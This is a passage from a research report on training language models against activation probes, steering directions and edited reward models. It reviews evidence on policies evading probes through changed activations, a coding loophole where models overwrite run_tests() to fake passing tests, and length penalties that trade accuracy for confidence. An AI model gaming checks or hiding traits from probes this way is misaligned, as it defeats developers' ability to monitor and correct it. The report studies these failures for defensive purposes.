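The injected average also has its own effect, because the nonlinear computation that follows processes it differently depending on the rest of the response. This holds even for a head in the last layer, since in a standard transformer its output still feeds that layer's feed-forward block, a small nonlinear network, before the model produces its answer.

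### Frozen scorers and live scorers

So far this report has treated the activations as fixed, but during training the policy can influence them. How it does so depends on which model produces them.

A frozen scorer may be a separate judge or a copy of the original policy with a probe attached, as in *Features as Rewards*. In either case, the score is a fixed function $R(y)$ of the response $y$, so only a change in the text can raise it. The same is true of a steered judge if its weights and steering vector are both fixed.

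A frozen steered judge and a frozen probe are alike in this respect. Experiments with frozen probes are fair evidence that a policy can find text that fools such a scorer, but poor evidence about which text would fool a particular steered judge. They also show that freezing the scorer does not prevent over-optimisation. When Fel and colleagues trained for long enough against a harmfulness direction on a frozen copy of the model, the answers to harmful requests turned into moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, which scored as harmless.

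With a live scorer, the reward depends on the policy's weights $\theta$ both through the text that they produce and through the activations that they compute for that text. Suppose a direction reward penalises flattery. The policy gives a flattering answer with probability $p = 0.8$, and the flattering text has a projection of $c = 1$ on the sycophancy direction, while honest text has a projection of 0. The average reward is

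$$J = -\,p\,c = -0.8$$

If training halves $p$, which is a text-driven change, the average reward rises to −0.4 because the policy flatters users half as often. If training halves $c$ instead, which is a weight-driven change, the average reward also rises to −0.4, but four answers in five still flatter users. Since the reward is the same, you can't tell from a training curve which change happened.

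### The two terms of the gradient

The general case follows from the product rule. Write the average reward for a prompt as a sum over responses, with a reward that may depend on the weights:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(\theta, y)$$

Differentiating, and using $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R\right]$$

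The first term on the right-hand side of this equation changes which responses the policy writes. The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla R]$ changes a response's score without changing the response itself. With a frozen scorer, $\nabla R$ is zero. In the flattery example, the derivative of $J$ is $-c = -1$ with respect to $p$ and $-p = -0.8$ with respect to $c$, so following the full gradient would push on the activations almost as hard as on the behaviour.

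The extra term has long been known. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) describes a version of its algorithm for rewards that depend on the policy's own parameters. This version adds $\nabla R$ to the usual update.

GRPO and similar methods leave it out because they treat the reward as a plain number attached to a finished response. The same weights score all the rollouts in a group, so no comparison between rollouts can favour a smaller $c$. The policy gradient therefore doesn't directly reward changed activations on unchanged text. Such changes can still happen as a side effect, because the same weights produce the text and the activations. An update that makes honest answers more likely may also alter how the model represents flattery. Fel and colleagues warn that detaching the score, which means keeping gradients from flowing through it, "does not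 freeze the reader". The method doesn't determine whether the side effect makes flattery easier or harder for the scorer to detect.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if the direction reward is the only reward and $c$ halves for every response, the advantages stay the same and training continues as before. But if the direction reward is added to a reward for correct answers, the penalty for flattery loses half its weight, and the developer may not notice.

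Some methods do include $\nabla R$, by differentiating a loss through the policy's activations. The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, is weak in this case because it depends only on token probabilities. It discourages text-driven change but can miss weight-driven change. In the flattery example, moving $p$ from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a KL divergence of about 0.38, while halving $c$ gives zero if the later layers can compensate so that the token probabilities stay the same. With such a penalty, these methods could therefore favour the change that leaves the behaviour the same.

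### Evidence on the extra term

Fel and colleagues ran a control that comes close to isolating the extra term. They trained Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion) to give fewer harmful answers. They started with a loss computed on a frozen copy of the model, whose gradient could reach the policy only through its token probabilities. They then added a loss whose gradient passed through a fixed probe into the policy's own activations. Adding this second loss lowered the original probe's AUC on answers that the trained model read from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Each setting had a single training run, so the sizes of these drops are rough, but their direction matches the algebraic prediction.

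Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a differentiated loss as their whole signal for reducing harm. Their probe gives each token a score $z$ that is positive when it detects harmful content, and training minimises

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

which reaches zero once $z$ is at or below −1. The model writes its own responses, but the printed objective has no policy-gradient term. What the model writes changes only because moving its activations alters what its later layers produce. (Fel and colleagues describe the method as keeping both terms.)

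When the probe stayed fixed, the loss went to zero for every model and probe type tested, while the answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures from 0 to 1 how far a model complies with harmful requests. Libon and colleagues call this a frozen probe, but only the classifier was frozen. It read the activations of the policy being trained, so it was a live scorer, and the result is not evidence against scoring text with a frozen copy.

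Harmful compliance did fall when they updated the probe after each change to the model. The flattery example suggests why. If shrinking $c$ is the easy way to reduce a penalty, remeasuring the direction on the current model removes most of the gain, and changing behaviour becomes the more lasting way to improve the score.

### Projecting out a direction in a model that is still learning

A direction projected out of a frozen judge's activations stays removed because training doesn't change the weights before or after the projection. The policy can at most write text that conveys the same trait to the judge in another way. If training can change the layers around the projection, the removed information may come back.

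Fel and colleagues derive this for a small linear network. An encoder turns the input into activations, a projection $P$ removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature $x_\bullet$, and a final layer with weights $w$ makes the prediction. Let $W_\bullet$ be the encoder weights that take in the unwanted feature, and let $\delta$ be the prediction error. Under gradient descent, these weights change at the rate

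$$\dot{W}_\bullet = -\,(P w)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_\bullet]$$

The factor $Pw$ is the part of the final layer that remains after the projection, and it can't be zero because the network still needs it for the legitimate features. The factor $\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_\bullet]$ is the error's correlation with the missing feature, which becomes large as soon as the projection removes something useful for prediction. Neither factor depends on how much of the feature the network has already rebuilt, so the rebuilding starts at the first step. It also happens along a direction that the final layer already uses. In the paper's simulation, the correlation between the feature and the final layer's input along that direction rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

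The network here was learning a prediction task for which the feature was useful. GRPO does not backpropagate through the scorer's projection, so this particular mechanism would operate only if a developer instead trained the policy by differentiating a loss through the projection.

### A steered scorer can be live too

If a policy grades its own answers and a vector steers only the grading pass, the scorer is both steered and live, so each update to the policy also changes the scorer. The algebra for live scorers then applies, and the vector also goes out of date. Fel and colleagues recomputed the harmfulness direction in their models during training and found that it had turned by about 50° in Mistral, even though the reward came from a frozen copy. The original probe's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84.

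Detection can still work after a turn like that because a probe only needs some direction that separates the two kinds of answers. Steering is probably more sensitive to the turn. After a turn of 50°, only about 64% of the old vector's length ($\cos 50° \approx 0.64$) lies along the new direction, and the perpendicular component shifts the judge's activations in a different direction. A developer could recompute the vector, which would change the reward in the middle of training, or avoid the problem by steering a frozen copy of the policy.

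A developer can measure how much of a change in score comes from the text by scoring the trained policy's responses twice, once with the original weights and once with the current ones. Suppose that in the flattery example $p$ has fallen to 0.6 and $c$ to 0.5, so the live score has risen from −0.8 to −0.3. With the original weights, where $c$ is still 1, the new responses score −0.6. So 0.2 of the gain comes from the text and 0.3 from the weights. Even the part that comes from the text is not necessarily an improvement, since the policy may have found wording that flatters just as much but scores better. Checking for this requires reading the answers or scoring them with a judge that had no part in training.

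The table compares the main arrangements. The first two rows assume that the scorer's weights and any steering vector stay fixed.

| Arrangement | Whose activations determine the score | What can raise the score | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered judge | A separate model's, altered while it reads the response | Different text | Text that suits the steered judge without being better, including faults that steering has hidden from it |
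| Probe or direction reward on a frozen copy | The original model's, as it reads the response | Different text | Text that scores well on the probe or direction while the trait remains |
| Probe or direction reward on the live policy, with an ordinary policy gradient | The current policy's | Different text, and changed activations as a side effect | The same exploits in the text, and a score whose meaning drifts |
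| Loss differentiated through the live policy's activations | The current policy's | Changed activations directly, with or without different text | Activations that satisfy the probe while the behaviour continues |

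## Does editing a reward model's activations remove what a policy would exploit?

A trained reward model usually computes its score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is its activations at the last token and $w$ is a fixed vector called the reward head. In 2026 several groups tried to remove biases from such models by editing the activations or the head, without retraining. The edits mostly work on pairs of responses chosen in advance. It is much less clear whether they would still work in training, because none of these groups trained a policy on an edited model.

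### Projecting out a bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, computed each bias direction as a difference of averages, using the activations just before the reward head. They made the directions perpendicular to one another, scaled them to length one, and projected them all out, an operation called null-space projection:

$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{k} (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k$$

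Nearly all their experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which removes the directions $p_k$ completely. Because the head is linear, the edited model is in effect a new linear probe on a frozen network.

Their test of length bias used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a padded version of that answer of about 477, and an incorrect answer of about 184. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, preferred the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was padded. The four newer models were biased toward shorter answers. One from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was short but only 56.2% when it was padded, perhaps because its developers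 had tried to train out a preference for length.

Projection brought the Allen model to 81.9% and 75.5%, closing most of the gap. The DeBERTa model ended at 45.8% and 46.6%, close to chance, because an edit that removes a preference for length can't supply a better basis for choosing between answers.

Editing the length direction also had different effects outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the edit lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen model. Before the edit, the Allen model gave longer responses lower scores in mathematics and higher scores elsewhere. The edit shifted its scores in favour of longer responses in both cases.

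Expressions of uncertainty gave clearer results. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After projection, the loss was at most 1.8 points. But projection also weakened the models' preference for directness when it was deserved. On questions they ranked correctly, the four newer models preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one at least 84% of the time before projection, and between 55% and 77% of the time after it.

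Editing activations reduced position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list, in only some models. On multiple-choice mathematics, the spread in the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions A to D fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the smallest newer model's spread fell only from 17.2 to 16.0. The edits did little harm to general accuracy. With the length, position and uncertainty edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

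### Biases that resist a single direction

Agreement with the user is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could rank correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out an agreement direction often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, on one set of questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions that the model had got wrong by itself, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the Allen model, on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

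This seems to be because these models represent agreement with a wrong user in much the same way as agreement with a right one. A linear classifier trained to distinguish the two reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A projection cannot remove one and keep the other if no direction separates them.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to writing style as resistant. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37 for one combination. The evidence that this bias resists projection is weaker. After they removed one direction, a new classifier detected style with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.62 and padding with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.77. By that measure, a single direction captured style at least as well as length, although style was harder to detect in the first place.

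### Editing the head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) started from a wider range of faults. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one at the same length with a single flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One model preferred it in only 21% of pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

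For each type of flaw that a model handled badly, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs that fooled it and averaged the difference in activations, flawed minus sound. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that these directions span. HARVE changes the head to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

For a linear scorer, this is equivalent to null-space projection with different directions and an adjustable strength. With strength $\alpha$, the part of the head that lies in the flaw directions becomes $(1 - \alpha)Pw$, which is zero at $\alpha = 1$ and changes sign above it. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model, and all eight values are above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, the model penalises these directions one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward them.

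This reversal helps on the benchmark because the flawed answer tends to lie further along those directions. In training, however, it could teach a policy to add unnecessary caveats.

Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on the targeted flaws rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. On the other flaws, three models got slightly worse. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose by 5.3 points on average, though one model gained 20.7 and the other seven averaged 3.1. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench results in choosing $\alpha$, so these gains aren't fully independent evidence. They ran all the tests on fixed pairs and say they did not study use in reinforcement learning.

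### Suppressing features in early layers

Both of these methods act at the last step, where the scorer is linear. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead edits activations in early layers and lets the rest of the reward model process the result, so it is the closest of the three to a steered scorer.

The tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer vector $f$ in which nearly every number is zero, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from $f$. Training minimises

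$$\|h - \mathrm{Dec}(f)\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second, the sum of the absolute values in $f$, keeps most of those values at zero. Each position in $f$ is a feature, and many respond to something a person can recognise. The public autoencoders that Sun and colleagues used have 131,072 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. In the layers they edited, only 34 to 50 features were active at a time.

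SteerRM identifies formatting features using 500 generated pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. It ranks features by how much more strongly they respond to Markdown, relative to how much that difference varies, and keeps the top ten from the first ten layers. One of the ten responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. While the reward model reads a response, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and passes on the decoded activations.

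RM-Bench is suited to testing this. The correct answer has the more attractive presentation in its easy pairs, the wrong answer does in its hard pairs, and the two match in its normal pairs. Across six reward models, editing the activations raised average accuracy on the hard pairs from 46.2% to 53.5%, but lowered it from 88.1% to 83.0% on the easy pairs and by 1 point on the normal pairs. The loss on easy pairs is expected, since a bias toward attractive presentation had raised those scores.

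A scorer that ignored presentation would do equally well on easy and hard pairs. The gap between them shrank from about 42 points to about 30, so roughly 70% of it remains. Some of that may reflect length, which RM-Bench also varies, but a policy would probably still gain by formatting its answers heavily.

The same pipeline also worked on politeness, another superficial cue. Adding phrases like "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and code pairs lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

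Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an autoencoder. In a Skywork model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard pairs, because the model had begun to prefer the plainer answer whether or not it was correct. They conclude that sparse features are necessary because the raw difference mixes formatting with quality. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they subtracted the full vector at several consecutive layers. Each layer passes its activations to the next, so the later subtractions partly repeated the earlier ones. Projection might have worked better, since it removes only as much of the direction as is present.

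Editing sparse features can also overcorrect. When Sun and colleagues applied the ten features found in the Skywork model to another reward model built on the same base, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, while accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. Passing activations through the autoencoder also introduces errors. Even with no feature set to zero, doing this at one layer shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on the model's own scale. A policy could exploit those errors too. Sun and colleagues tested only on fixed pairs, and pairs that differ only in formatting would not reveal such errors.

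### Length bias under best-of-n selection

Null-space projection is the only one of these edits that has been tested under some optimisation. To test the length edit, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, analyses this test further. Both papers compare the edit with a correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) that leaves the activations unchanged. The correction fits a curve of reward against length over responses to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores.

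The correction succeeded by the measure it was designed for, reducing the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection, like GRPO, only compares answers to the same prompt, and the correlation returned in those comparisons. On AlpacaEval prompts, it was stronger than before the correction in three of the four newer reward models. All four now favoured short answers, and in one the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. On school mathematics, the correlation grew stronger in all four newer models, but favoured long answers.

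An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a quick question gets answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and an essay question gets answers of 500 and 520 words that both score 5. Across all four answers, reward rises by about 0.01 per word, but length makes no difference between answers to the same question. Subtracting 0.01 per word removes the overall trend, but the shorter answer to each question now scores 0 and the longer one scores −0.2.

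The errors did modest harm. With the Allen model, the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, selections became significantly worse with two of the five reward models, became slightly better with two, and showed no clear change with one.

Projection did better, weakening the link between reward and length within AlpacaEval prompts for all five reward models, from an average strength of 0.10 to 0.04, and improving the selections of four of them. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the DeBERTa model. Projection's advantage may be due more to the data used than to working inside the model. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues computed the direction from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompt, and selection also compares answers to the same prompt. A score correction fitted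 in that way might have done just as well.

Neither paper checked whether the selected answers had changed in other respects, such as how confident they sounded.

### A length penalty that changed something else

Lamparth and colleagues did measure other changes when they trained a policy. Their subject is what they call reward bias substitution, in which a correction for one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on scores from a frozen Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length:

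$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, and the table shows averages over the four runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In TriviaQA, the model answers trivia questions in its own words and states how confident it is.

| | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
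| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called it a success. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The penalty caused this damage, since training without it left accuracy and confidence at the original model's levels.

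Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy that drops hedges reduces its length penalty and tends to earn a higher score. They did not directly test whether the policy relied more on confidence, and this mechanism seems to be only part of the explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase comes from lower accuracy, which remains unexplained. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for accuracy at the strongest penalty, and the experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

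The policy might also have substituted sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. In the GRPO runs, though, the rate at which the model abandoned its answers when a user pushed back did not change significantly.

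### Why fixed pairs can't settle the question

The benchmark results for the edited models can't rule out a similar outcome, and Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their construction is simple enough to follow. Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding its length, some other irrelevant feature and its true quality, and a correction removes the length term. Suppose also that in the starting policy's responses these three features follow a normal distribution with variances of 1 and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a reward with weights $c$ shifts the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing the weight on length therefore changes average quality by

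$$\Delta = -\frac{\Sigma_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

The correction raises quality by $0.5/\beta$ if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5 between length and quality, and lowers it by the same amount if they tend to be better, with a covariance of +0.5. The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same in both cases, so the benchmark scores are too, even if the benchmark measures true quality perfectly.

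One way around this is to sample the test responses from the starting policy and reweight them to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable once training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, and exploits are likely to be among those responses.

### What carries over to a steered scorer

The table lists the most demanding test that these papers report for each correction.

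| Correction | Where it acts | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Activations before the reward head | Best-of-64 for length, fixed pairs for other biases |
| HARVE | Reward head | Fixed pairs |
| SteerRM | Activations in early layers | Fixed pairs |
| Curve subtracted from the scores | Score | Best-of-64 |
| Length penalty | Score | Training a policy with GRPO |

Only the length penalty was used to train a policy, and it does not involve activations. Its result is still relevant to steered scorers because GRPO uses only the final score. If a correction anywhere in the scorer stops one feature from earning reward, the policy can still exploit any other feature that raises the score, and there are usually many. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit of the Skywork model they used, which found that it gives higher scores for triple spaces between words and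 for invented quotations from named officials. Steering against length would not obviously affect either preference. An Activation Reward Model has the same problem if its examples show only one bias.

Steering may not produce the same trade of length for accuracy. A length penalty lowers the reward equally for every token, whereas a steered reward model might still reward a long answer that needs its length. Steering could also make the reward model respond more or less strongly to confidence. Repeating the GRPO runs with the length direction projected out of the reward model instead of the penalty, and measuring accuracy and confidence in the same way, could settle much of this. The experiment would need only modest compute, since the original runs trained a small add-on to a 3-billion-parameter model.

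## What happened when a steering direction was used to penalise a policy?

Two experiments from 2026 trained a policy on a reward that depended on how far its responses lay along a steering direction (the projection). Neither steered a scorer, so both tested direction rewards. Their results seem to conflict. Penalising a sycophancy direction lowered the projection but had little visible effect on sycophancy. Penalising a "shortcut" direction cut cheating on programming problems by at least three quarters.

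### A penalty on the sycophancy direction

A researcher at Stanford University trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 1,000 science questions. Each prompt offered one right and one wrong answer, and the user claimed to be pretty sure of the wrong one. The model explained its reasoning briefly and chose a letter. GPT-4.1-mini then rated from 0 to 100 how far the explanation deferred to the user's belief. The reward had three terms:

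$$r = c \;-\; \frac{J}{100} \;-\; \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is the judge's rating. The projection $p$ measures how far the response's average activation at layer 20 lies along a persona vector for sycophancy. The constants $\mu = -15.96$ and $\sigma = 2.22$ are the mean and standard deviation of $p$ over the untrained model's responses. (An appendix prints the reward without $c$, which leaves some doubt about whether this run rewarded correct answers at all.)

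Before training, the researcher checked that the vector affects behaviour. Adding twice the vector at layer 20 raised the judged sycophancy of the model's answers to 20 held-out questions from 4 to 90, and the answers stayed coherent. Adding or subtracting about three times the vector or more made the answers incoherent.

This is good evidence that the vector controls sycophancy in open-ended conversation, where it was derived, but weaker evidence that it does so in the training task. The short explanations in this task scored near zero on a general sycophancy rubric, which looks for flattery and validation, so the researcher wrote a separate rubric for deference. The vector may therefore point towards a kind of sycophancy that these explanations rarely contain.

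Two simpler rewards served as comparisons. The table shows how each trained model differed from the untrained one on 200 held-out prompts.

| Reward | Share of correct answers | Judge's deference score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +0.035 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correct answers and judge, first seed | +0.050 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correct answers and judge, second seed | +0.080 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
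| Correct answers, judge and projection | +0.005 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

The judge's deference score and the projection onto the sycophancy vector moved in opposite directions even when the reward didn't include the vector. Training against the judge lowered the deference score but raised the projection slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation towards sycophancy. The original model's activations showed the same rise when it read the new explanations, so the text caused it.

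The projection rose when it was not part of the reward, but fell by 2.76, or 1.2 standard deviations, when it was. The judge's score did not change significantly. The researcher concluded that the policy had met the probe's criterion but not the judge's.

The conclusion is plausible, but a non-significant change doesn't establish it. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −5.5 to +2.1 for the change in the judge's score. That range includes the improvement from the first judge-only run, so deference may have fallen about as much as it did there. Only one training run used this reward, and the judge-only runs show that the seed can matter a lot.

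### How the projection crowded out the judge

The weights in the reward explain much of the result. The judge's term and a correct answer can each contribute at most 1, but the projection term has no limit. Moving a response one standard deviation further from sycophancy raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, or replacing a wrong answer with the right one.

In the held-out results, the projection fell by 2.01 when measured by running the original model on the trained policy's responses. That fall added $2.01/2.22 \approx 0.91$ to the reward. The fall in the judge's score added 0.017 and the extra correct answers added 0.005, so the projection supplied about 98% of the gain. GRPO compares total rewards within a group of rollouts, so the term with the most variation largely determines which rollouts are reinforced.

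The run is thus a fair test of what happens when nearly all the available reward comes from one direction. It is much weaker evidence about a direction that supplies only a small share of the reward. The researcher gave both penalties a weight of 1 and tried no other ratio, and calls a sweep over the weights the most direct next step.

The responses scored above 90 out of 100 for coherence in every condition, so a developer reading a few rollouts could easily have missed the problem.

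### What the audit found

To find out where the fall in the projection came from, the researcher ran the trained policy's responses through both the original and the trained model. The projection fell by 2.01 in the original model and by 2.76 in the trained model. So about 73% of the fall came from the text, and the remaining 0.75, or 27%, came from changes in the weights.

Training changed only a small LoRA adapter, which the researcher switched off to score each rollout. The reward was therefore computed with the original, frozen model, and the extra 0.75 could not have contributed to it. This doesn't fit the researcher's interpretation that the policy had changed its own forward pass to help lower the projection.

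The change in activations must be a side effect of learning to write different text, since the same weights produce both. In the coding environment described below, another researcher found that a probe's reading on fixed transcripts of cheating fell by 0.17 during training that used no probe in the reward.

The judge-only run had a much smaller gap between the two readings, only 0.03. That run also changed the projection of the text far less, so a smaller gap would be expected even if the weight-driven shift were only a by-product, and the result does not clearly support the researcher's interpretation. A control could separate the two explanations by training against the projection onto a random direction, with the adapter switched off in the same way. If the shift is only a by-product, a similar weight-driven shift should appear along the random direction.

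In the audit, the policy produced text that scored well without appearing much less deferential, even though the scorer was frozen. Anyone who monitored the trained model through its own activations would also have judged it less sycophantic than its text warranted, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the audit provides no evidence that a policy will learn to disguise its activations when the scorer is frozen.

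### A penalty on shortcuts in coding

The coding experiment used an environment from *Steering RL Training*, a project on ways to stop reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. A model writes solutions to programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate them. The model can define its own `run_tests()`, which then replaces the real tests. Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its responses before training. After 200 steps of GRPO with the loophole open, it cheated successfully on about 79% of evaluation problems.

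Two other researchers ran a version of this environment with Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose these models because both predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so any cheating should come from the new training. A response got a reward of 3.5 if it passed whichever tests were in place and 0.5 if it failed. Both models first wrote replacement tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. They then went back to solving problems honestly, but succeeded too rarely to get much reward. Finally, they learned to write a test function that only prints a message such as "All tests passed".

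The shortcut direction came from 80 pairs of sentences about everyday cases of gaming a measure. In one pair, about a support desk scored on closing tickets, one sentence is a proposal to close them without fixing anything and the other is a proposal to fix the problem. The researchers built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in the same way, but the shortcut direction followed the rate of cheating most closely.

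Their method, Advantage Modification, uses a rollout's shortcut score $s$ to reduce its reward before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation. In outline, the two versions are

$$\text{additive: } r' = r - \alpha\,q(s) \qquad\qquad \text{multiplicative: } r' = r \cdot g_\alpha(s), \quad 0 < g_\alpha(s) < 1$$

where $q(s) \ge 0$ is a penalty and $g_\alpha(s)$ is a sigmoid gate that falls as the shortcut score rises. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength.

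Both versions are one-sided. They lower the reward for a high shortcut score but never raise it for a low one, so no rollout can receive more than its task reward. This removes the incentive that dominated the sycophancy run, where the policy could always gain by pushing the projection lower. A one-sided version of that run's penalty would replace the last term with $-\max(0,\ (p-\mu)/\sigma)$. If the projections were normally distributed at the start, the average penalty would be about 0.4, so the policy could gain at most that much on average by reducing it.

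### Why subtracting a penalty can fail

The table gives the percentage of held-out problems on which each model cheated when it had the chance.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no intervention | 99.9 | 78.9 |
| Policy steered during rollouts | 72.3 | 53.4 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 47.8 |
| Multiplicative discount | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| Loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5 | 1.9 |

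The multiplicative version did far better, which may be because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Suppose that one rollout in a group of four cheats and earns 3.5, while the other three try honestly, fail and earn 0.5 each. The cheating rollout has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Subtracting 2 from the cheating rollout's reward leaves it with 1.5, which is still the highest in the group, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is 1.73 again. In this group, a penalty below 3 doesn't change the advantages, a penalty of exactly 3 makes all four rewards equal, and a larger penalty makes the cheating rollout the worst.

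*Steering RL Training* reports this failure in its own runs. Its penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution, but the monitor that applied it could make mistakes. With the rewards in the example above, if a monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating still earns an average of $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$, more than an honest failure earns. One of the project's three runs with a simulated 90% accurate monitor learned to cheat. The project concludes that the expected reward for cheating must fall below the small format reward that most failed attempts receive.

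A larger additive penalty also takes more reward from honest attempts that are mistakenly given high shortcut scores, because it subtracts the same amount from any two rollouts with the same score, regardless of their task reward. Phi-4-mini's coding accuracy declined when $\alpha$ rose from 2 to 5. A multiplicative discount reduces each reward in proportion to its size, so failed attempts with little task reward lose little. It doesn't protect correct solutions in this way, because they receive the same task reward as cheating ones and lose as much of it if they are mistakenly scored as shortcuts.

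The penalty's strength also mattered in the multiplicative version. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, and changed little at higher values. This is what we would expect if the discount worked only once it pushed the reward for cheating below the reward for honest failure, but the researchers' only explanation is that the gate concentrates on high-reward rollouts.

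The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with an intervention ended either with almost no cheating or with a rate of 40% to 60%, so a different seed could plausibly reverse the order of the additive penalty and the steered rollouts. A different seed is less likely to explain the gap between 64.8% and 24.9%, particularly since the other model shows a similar gap.

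### Which token the score came from

According to its description, Advantage Modification reads the shortcut score at the last token of the prompt. Taken literally, this would make the method useless. In a causal transformer, an activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so all rollouts from one prompt would share the same activation there and receive the same score.

GRPO would then remove the score entirely. An additive penalty shared by the whole group cancels, like any constant shift, and in the multiplicative version every reward shrinks by the same factor $g$:

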